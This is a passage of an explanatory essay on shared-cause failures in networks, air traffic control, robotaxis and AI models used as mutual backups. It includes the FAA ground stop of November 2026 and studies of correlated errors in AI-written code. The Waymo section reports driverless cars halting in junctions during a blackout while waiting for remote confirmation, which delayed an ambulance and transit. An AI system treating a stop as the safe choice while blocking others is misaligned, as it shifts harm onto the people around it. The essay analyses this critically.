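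Facebook had a circular dependency, a loop in which two systems each need the other to start or recover. Its engineers needed their tools to repair the network, but the tools depended on that network. A black start has to break the same kind of loop between a dead grid and its power stations. These loops are easy to overlook because both systems work as long as both are already running. Breaking one takes something that depends on neither system, such as a hydroelectric station with its own battery or an engineer who can walk up to the router.

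The AWS outage also broke internal tools, but engineers evidently had another way to reach the systems they needed, and they repaired key tools within 87 minutes. The circular dependency was worse at Facebook, where the ordinary and emergency routes failed together. A company that relies on an AI agent for repairs could create a similar dependency if the agent can reach the equipment only through the network it is meant to repair.

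Facebook had practised for large failures in what it called "storm" drills, in which engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to see how the rest would cope. The drills helped at the end of the outage, when staff had to restore services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. However, Janardhan wrote that they had never run a drill in which the whole backbone went down. Staff had therefore not practised getting into the equipment when all their usual means of access had failed.

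Janardhan argued that the tight security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event because it gave better protection every day. That is reasonable for a social network, but a hospital or grid operator might choose differently, because six hours without service could kill people.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 15:30 Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, communications and radar data became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude air traffic over the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 20:15. This was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026), and the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026)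 gives the FAA's account of the afternoon.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them. The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

Nobody was hurt, partly because air traffic control has a simple fallback for when its normal means of control is lost. Controllers can keep aircraft on the ground, where they are safe, and concentrate on those already flying. Scribner (2026) reports in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time and that all of them landed safely. The fallback still needs controllers who can handle thousands of flights with unreliable radar and radio, which these controllers could do because they directed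 aircraft every day.

The fault began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. The job included installing a new router to pass data between older parts of the FAA's network and newer digital equipment. The Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026) reports how Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the installation to Congress on 1 December. Technicians tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. When they tried again on 13 November, it still would not configure properly, because the main fibre line had a fault that the technician did not know about. Bedford said that the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

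The FAA put the flood at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Modern equipment should cope with that, but much of the FAA's is old. *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the newer routers stayed up while the flood overwhelmed Cisco equipment from 2001.

Bedford said the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation" of a router (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The next day Duffy blamed L3Harris, and his department asked its inspector general to investigate the company (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). Duffy also acknowledged that the government had not overseen the contractor well enough (Ryan, *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026).

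L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, replied that it worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (Burke, 2026, in *L3Harris Technologies*). All of these accounts could be true. Two routers might be incompatible only in an unusual state, and forcing an installation over a faulty line might have produced that state. But each party puts the responsibility on someone else and has a reason to do so. L3Harris faces an investigation, Hewlett Packard Enterprise wants to keep selling routers, and Duffy is asking Congress for about $50 billion to replace old equipment.

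According to Moon (2026), in *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, the FAA already had 68 of these devices in place, and none had stopped the country's flights. But 68 successes in a row don't show that the risk was very small. If each installation had a 4% chance of causing a major failure, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.96^68) of completing all 68 safely. If the chance of failure were 1%, that figure would be about 50%. The FAA could reasonably have believed that the procedure worked, but it had no good basis for thinking that the risk of a nationwide failure was as low as one in a thousand.

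Finding the source of the flood was probably harder than stopping it. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked traffic from the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Duffy complained that the company took too long to pinpoint and contain the problem. L3Harris has since promised to invest in better monitoring, but Hanson notes that the company did not disclose in its statement how long it took to trace the flood. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay better monitoring would have prevented.

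### Why spare routes did not contain the fault

If a digger cuts one cable in a network, a spare route lets the data travel along another. When too many messages flood the network, the lines still work but are overloaded, and every spare route gives those messages another way to spread.

The new device could broadcast, which means sending copies of a message to many recipients. After the ground stop, the FAA turned this function off on more than 60 similar devices. Broadcasting can multiply traffic. If each router that receives a message passes it to three others, there are 59,049 copies after ten steps. If the routes form a loop, copies also return to routers that have already forwarded them, which forward them again. Engineers call this a broadcast storm and normally set up networks to prevent it. The FAA and L3Harris have not published enough detail to confirm that this is what happened,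 but it would explain how one site in Arkansas could disturb centres across the country.

The old routers were probably also a common cause of failure, because although the 22 centres are in separate cities, many apparently relied on equipment that the same flood could overwhelm. Individual radios have backups as well, and the FAA says switching to one seldom takes more than a minute. Those backups are a good solution for a broken transmitter, but not for a network failure at 17 centres.

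The ground stop of January 2023 had a different shared cause, a corrupted file. Technicians found it in both the main and the backup copy of the system that sends safety notices to pilots, according to AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights*. A backup must be up to date to be useful, but copying everything from the main system also copies its errors. Keeping some older copies reduces that risk, though restoring from one loses the latest changes.

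A network can contain a flood of messages by limiting how many each site may send, or by automatically disconnecting a site that sends too many. L3Harris blocked Arkansas and Texas by hand. In the Iberian blackout, relays automatically disconnected the lines to France to contain the failure.

A barrier that relies on an automatic rule can cut off healthy equipment, as AWS's health checks did when they took working load balancers out of service. A limit on how much the rule can disconnect at once, like the one AWS promised, reduces that risk but may let part of a real flood through. Engineers can test where to set the limit, but the tests must include many faulty sites at once, because a rule that works for one faulty site may do harm when it applies to all of them.

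### Whether AI caused the outages of November 2026

The ground stop was one of several failures within a few days. Microsoft's Outlook email service had an outage, some JPMorgan Chase customers could not use the bank's services, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, asked several specialists about this possibility. There was no evidence of AI-assisted hacking, but AI could have contributed in two less dramatic ways.

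One is the amount of new code. AI helps engineers write and change software faster, and reviewers may not keep up. If a company makes 1,000 changes a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage, it has about one such outage a month. If AI allows it to make 3,000 changes of the same quality, it has about three. So AI could increase outages even if its code were as good as people's, unless testing improved at the same rate.

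The other is hurried security work. AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software very quickly, so institutions are rushing to repair old code before attackers reach it. Each repair changes a working system, and a rushed repair probably gets less testing. This could cause outages even at organisations that don't use AI. Delaying a repair is also risky, because the weakness stays open to attack.

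David Woods, an emeritus professor at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, blamed the pressure to work faster and spend less. He told Walker that organisations were cutting cross-checks, tests and other safeguards. If he is right, AI adds to the pressure, but managers still decide how much testing to cut.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, called the outages cascading failures, "a decades-old phenomenon", and said they had nothing to do with writing or releasing code with AI. In a cascading failure, one part of a system fails and overloads the next. Microsoft's explanation fits this description. The company said a months-old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity together overwhelmed its servers during recovery. The security specialist Bruce Schneier added that people tend to see patterns in coincidences.

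Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the week ending 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical. The number of reports depends on how many people an outage affects, so a few failures at very large companies can produce a record week even if failures are no more frequent. The count of outages is therefore more useful than the number of reports for judging whether AI is making outages more common.

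That count is small, though. If major outages happen independently at an average rate of five a month, about 27% of months will have three or fewer. If AI had raised the average to seven, the share would be about 8%, and if AI had doubled it to ten, about 1%. The figures are therefore good evidence against a doubling in that month, but they don't rule out a smaller increase.

Fong-Jones's argument also leaves open what starts a cascade. Cascading explains how a small fault becomes a large outage, but AI-written code could cause that first fault as easily as any other code. AWS's race condition and Facebook's faulty command show that large cascades can happen without anyone blaming AI, but they aren't evidence of how often AI starts one.

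AI was probably not the main cause of that week's outages, although it may have contributed to one or two. The biggest failure began when a technician installed a router on a faulty line. Chase blamed an internal software bug but did not say who or what had written the code, and United mentioned only a technology problem. Walker reports that most of the outages were attributed to software patching, but the explanations from Chase, United, Microsoft and the FAA do not mention an urgent security patch.

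With better records of which changes AI wrote, which ones people reviewed and which ones caused an outage, companies could see whether AI's changes fail more often than other changes. They could also see whether the growing number of changes is causing more outages, even if each one is as safe as before.

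## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that about 130,000 homes and businesses lost electricity. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless cars to handle dark traffic lights, and it had remote staff to help the cars in unclear situations. Even so, many of the cars stopped at or in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

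### Why the cars waited for a person

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then they take turns crossing. Sometimes the car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and the check had worked well in smaller outages.

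The check makes sense for a single car. A signal that looks dark may be a working red light that the cameras can't detect, and a car that treats it as a stop sign could pull out in front of crossing traffic.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and the assistants took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

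Early accounts offered other explanations. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks, which would have cut the cars off from their remote assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered that possibility and also suggested that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. A general loss of contact seems unlikely, because more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Poor queue management is harder to rule out. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and an assistant who answers the second car in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves.

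### How a small team runs out of time

Consider a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which needs one minute of help every ten hours. The average number of helpers at work is

cars × minutes per request ÷ minutes between requests

which gives 1,000 × 1 ÷ 600, or fewer than two. Suppose the company plays safe and keeps ten on duty. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than ten of them will need help at the same moment for less than a minute a year.

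Then a blackout makes every car request help every ten minutes. The same formula gives 1,000 × 1 ÷ 10, so the company needs 100 helpers. With only ten, more than half the fleet is at a standstill within ten minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that few are still driving and sending new requests. The table shows the length at which the queue settles if each car drives for ten minutes between one answer and its next request. The cars not counted in each row are being helped.

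| Helpers on duty | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 890 | 89 minutes |
| 25 | 250 | 725 | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 500 | 450 | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 909 | 0 | None |

The ten helpers are a good backup when a thousand cars run into problems separately, but a very poor one when all the cars have the same problem at once. This is another common-cause failure, in which there are too few people to help every car that needs it.

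Waymo's real rates are not public, but the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At the invented rates above, 3,000 cars would keep five assistants busy on a normal day, so 70 would seem more than enough. But the blackout alone could have required more than 80, since 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If the 70 work in shifts, fewer would have been available.

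*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a remote support centre for driverless cars. In the model, software simulates several possible futures whenever a car asks for help, so each request creates a batch of jobs. A blackout can produce a much larger batch because it affects the whole fleet in an area.

A company could hire enough people for the worst day, but in the example about 98 of the hundred would have nothing to do on every other day. Calling in reserves is cheaper but takes time, and the imaginary fleet can come to a standstill within minutes. Reducing the number of questions is better. Hundreds of cars were sending questions about separate junctions, but most of the answers depended on a single fact, that the power was out, which one person could have sent to the whole fleet.

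### Effects on traffic and emergency services

Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The regulator defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The total works out at about two stops per car, though several accounts mistook it for the number of stranded cars. Waymo added that some of the stops came from ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving rather than dark traffic signals.

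*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The agency filed the comments on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments as well.

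Three incidents affected the fire department:

- Firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that other units could get through.
- A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a fire engine or other unit on its way to a second fire, although the first unit had reached that fire within four minutes. The city had twice sent driverless-car companies a message to avoid the area.

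Emergency dispatchers could call a Waymo hotline to have a car moved. That evening they called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. The hotline was a second human fallback, and the same event overloaded it because every stranded car could generate a call as well as a request. An emergency on 8 June 2025 had already given Waymo a warning. Dispatchers then spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

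Waymo sent roadside crews and tow trucks to the cars as a last resort. They retrieved 62, KQED reported. Firefighters can also take control of a car and move it, but they may first have to try hand signals and then talk to the company through the car's speaker. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car, while the city's records show at least four. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance".

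The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency and often didn't write incidents down. The agency also admits that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut. It doesn't say in its filing whether any patient got worse because the ambulance was late.

### Whether stopping was the cautious choice

Waymo argued, very likely correctly, that the power cut and the dead traffic lights were the main causes of the gridlock. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city asked residents to stay at home. Waymo's cars made the gridlock worse in places where an ambulance or a bus needed to pass.

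The company also points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is good evidence that they could usually handle a dark junction. But that total includes the easy hours before 5 p.m., and it may include crossings that followed a long wait. Prompt crossings also don't make up for the failures, because a car that blocks a lane for half an hour delays everyone behind it.

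Waymo also argues that the cars waited to avoid crossing when they shouldn't. That is cautious for one car if a helper responds promptly. But a robotaxi stopped in a junction, unlike an aircraft held on the ground, is in other people's way. When hundreds of cars stop and nobody answers, the danger shifts to people outside the cars, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

Smith argues that such a stop should not count as a safe fallback. Under the industry's standard for automated driving, a "level 4" car must be able to reach a state of minimal risk without a person's help, and he wants the standard to set a minimum for what that state can be. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3, the class that still relies on a person. His distinction is useful because whether a car counts as driving itself would then depend partly on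 how good its fallback is. Pulling over before asking for help would be safer, though in dense traffic there may be no room to do so.

Waymo could also have suspended the service sooner. Its incident manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing that the company let trips continue so that riders would reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The utility's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. Waymo waited until its assistants were overwhelmed, and suspending the service only prevented new trips. The hardest part of the job remained, because the cars on the road still had to get through dark junctions to park or return to a depot. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

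Waymo says its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do. If so, the city might reasonably put up with an occasional traffic jam in return for fewer injuries. But that figure describes ordinary driving, and the company can keep the safety benefit while fixing how its cars behave in a blackout.

### What Waymo changed, and whether later events tested it

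Waymo told the regulator that an internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context and reduces the number of requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance."

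This is a sensible fix because it addresses the shared cause instead of adding staff. It also gives up little safety, because the check is least useful in a blackout, when the cars request it most. A signal that looks dark then almost certainly is, whereas on a normal day it might well be working. The risk is greatest at the edge of the marked region and when power returns, since some signals will be working. The instruction also has to reach the cars, which might not happen if an earthquake cut the mobile networks as well as the power.

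The company said it had also improved its surge staffing and hotline training, but Cooper could not tell the hearing how many people it had added. He also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required driverless-car companies to let emergency workers reach a person by telephone within 30 seconds. That will be fairly easy on an ordinary day, but in a blackout a company needs either far more staff answering calls or far fewer stranded cars.

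San Francisco wants state regulators to go further and require joint exercises and emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to disclose even the number of stoppages. Waymo later published the total, 1,593, but not the durations or locations, so the city can't tell whether most of the stops were delays of a few minutes or blocked routes to fire stations.

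No large power cut appears to have tested the new instructions in San Francisco during 2026, but the cars got into difficulty for other reasons. On 4 July, crowds and heavy traffic immobilised dozens of them around the fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), and more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Some ran out of charge in the gridlock (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). A message about dark signals would not have helped, because this was a different situation that affected all the cars at once, and Waymo would have needed to foresee it separately.

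On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded parts of the city. Waymo said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before suspending the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still stopped on flooded Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Reducing the fleet early was an improvement on December because it left fewer cars on the road to get stuck. But it depended on a forecast, and a substation fire comes without warning.

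## Several AI models as backups for one another

A company that depends on one AI model can pay for a second from another supplier and switch to it when the first stops working. However, both could go down at the same time if they run in the same data centres. The company can also use the second model to catch wrong answers, but this works only when the two models make their mistakes on different questions, and rival models often get the same things wrong.

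### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. Each service fails fairly often, but all three going down at once is unusual, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The times and explanations below come from WIRED, Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

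| Service | First sign of trouble (Pacific time) | Resolved | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 | 8:17, then further errors until 9:55 | A routing error (for the period up to 8:17) |

Claude and Grok probably failed for the same reason. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", though it did not name them. The timing also supports a shared cause. If each service had two such outages a month at random times, a Grok outage would begin within seven minutes of a Claude outage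 about one time in 1,500. Still, Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and has not said whose infrastructure was at fault.

ChatGPT's outage began 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI gave a separate cause for it. Some users of the social network X suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. That could have contributed, particularly to the later errors, but nobody has published traffic figures that would show whether it did.

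Competing AI companies may not have enough spare capacity to back one another up. Suppose three companies each serve a third of all users. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the others, each remaining company must carry 50% more traffic. If two fail, the third must carry three times its normal load. Very few companies would keep that many expensive AI chips idle, so a customer who can switch on a quiet day may find the backup full when everyone else is switching too. San Francisco's robotaxis had the same problem when too many of them needed remote assistants at once.

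Cloudflare, AWS and Microsoft's Azure reported no outages that day, though engineers usually suspect a large shared cloud or network company when several online services fail together. The likely link between Claude and Grok was a lease between two competitors, which a customer who had bought one as a backup for the other could easily have missed.

### Losing a model to a government order

A model can also become unavailable while all the machines are working. On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an American government order about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models over US*. It applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, and Anthropic turned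 both models off for all customers to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)*, 2026).

The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safety restrictions. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people. It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of leading models, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* reports. By September the company was offering newer versions of both.

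Anthropic's other models stayed available, so in this case even an older Claude model could have served as a backup. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so customers had little time to become dependent on it. A similar order covering several American companies would be much harder to get around, because a customer with three American suppliers would still depend on one government.

Some companies lost a model they had never bought directly. George Gerchow, quoted in IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026), warned that five or six of a company's software suppliers may use the same underlying model, so withdrawing it would affect them all at once. IANS, which advises companies on security, adds that most organisations have not mapped these dependencies. A hospital might buy its scheduling, billing and fault-reporting software from different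 firms and wrongly assume that the systems are independent.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Models that run on separate machines under separate governments can still give the same wrong answer. Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

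John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson's group later traced most of the shared failures to a small number of mistakes, mainly in geometry.

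Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained mathematically why this happens even when programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write which would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their versions fail on that input is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the chance that both fail on an input picked at random, take the average of θ² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

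chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently, the chance of both failing would be the square of the average. The variance measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread, and it can't be negative, so two versions written in the same way do worse than independent ones unless every input is equally hard. The beta-factor model takes the fraction of shared failures from past records, while this model shows how such failures can arise even if the versions share no parts.

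Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. One version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 1% × ½ × ½ = 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting among three versions does not help. On a hard input, each version has a 50% chance of failing, and the chance that at least two of the three fail is also 50%. The majority is therefore wrong on 0.5% of inputs, as often as one version alone.

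The table compares four cases in which a single version always fails 0.5% of the time.

| How difficulty is spread | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.5% of versions | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% of inputs defeat a tenth of versions | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% of inputs defeat half of versions | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% of inputs defeat four-fifths of versions | 0.4% | 0.56% |

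In the bottom row, voting makes the system worse because the few versions that get a hard input right are usually outnumbered. Emergencies are likely to be among the hardest inputs, so voting could give a group of AI models an excellent record in ordinary conditions but no benefit in a blackout.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions written by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method gets its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B. The formula becomes

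chance that both fail = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if versions made by the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It can also be negative, and then the pair fails together less often than independent versions would. If 1% of inputs cause half the versions made by method A to fail, and a separate 1% cause half of those made by method B to fail, two versions from different methods never fail together. In practice some overlap is likely, since both teams read the same specification and may misread the same unclear sentence.

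Les Hatton replied to the sceptics that several versions can be worth having even if they aren't independent. In the table's second row, two versions fail together twenty times as often as independent ones would, yet voting still removes more than 70% of the failures. For most companies the main objection was cost, because three teams of programmers cost about three times as much as one, but AI has made extra versions cheap.

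### Programs written by AI

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models and had each write the program in three programming languages. The models included several versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, and smaller ones such as Qwen and Gemma. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million-case trial.

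Twenty-seven of the 48 programs made no errors. The others often failed on the same inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Each program had to check two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. A program should do this by finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but many used the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

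Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures dropped from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. They describe this drop as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the failures in the trial. The other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program.

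Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, a program picked at random would fail 38% of the time, and a majority vote of three would fail 31% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs.

A single good program would have been better than a vote. None of the 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex contributed to the trial ever failed. But the researchers could only know this because they had a million test cases with correct answers, and nobody has a comparable set for restarting a damaged power grid.

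*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study with more varied tasks. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic checks, then measured how often a single program, or a majority of several, passed every test for its problem.

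One program succeeded 88% of the time, a majority vote of three succeeded 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five succeeded 91% of the time. Three programs achieved 43% of the improvement they would have achieved if they had failed independently, and five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, these figures dropped to 27% and 24%. Even the strongest pair of models succeeded 97% of the time when voting together, while the better of the two succeeded 98% of the time alone.

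The researchers calculated their independent baseline as if every test were equally hard, so some of the shortfall reflects hard tests rather than similarity between the models. This matters for understanding the models, but a customer who needs a backup is equally badly off either way.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying flaw, which showed up on different tests. A company that compared its backups only by which tests they failed could therefore think them more diverse than they are.

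### Shared errors in answers and forecasts

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that two models make on the same questions more often than chance would produce. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard called Helm, and those of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another, run by the company Hugging Face.

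When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions usually had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

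Random choice is a lenient standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose the same ones too. But the figures show that agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An AI model that checks another's repair plan could approve a bad plan for the same reason.

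They also found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. If that trend continued, buying the two best models would give a company less and less diversity.

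Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programming, where the failures of stronger models were less like those of other models. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs failed the same tests more often than their individual failure rates would suggest. Stronger programmers may avoid the simple errors that weaker models share, while the questions that strong models still get wrong may each have one very plausible wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the agreement on leaderboards, since two good models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is not known whether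 those models' wrong answers match more often.

Comparing two models' answers can catch a smaller share of their errors when the models are stronger. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.5%. Comparing their answers misses a quarter of each model's errors. Two strong models might each be wrong on 8% and give the same wrong answer on 4%. Fewer errors get through, but the comparison misses half of each model's errors.

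Forecasting gives a third kind of evidence, though it is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes had since become known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro concluded that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise.

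However, each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, so two models' errors on the same events are correlated even if their forecasts have nothing in common. If half the events happened and two programs gave random probabilities between 0 and 1, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, almost as high as the figure for the three AI models. Comparing the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this error, because they all make it in the same direction.

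### What would make the backups differ

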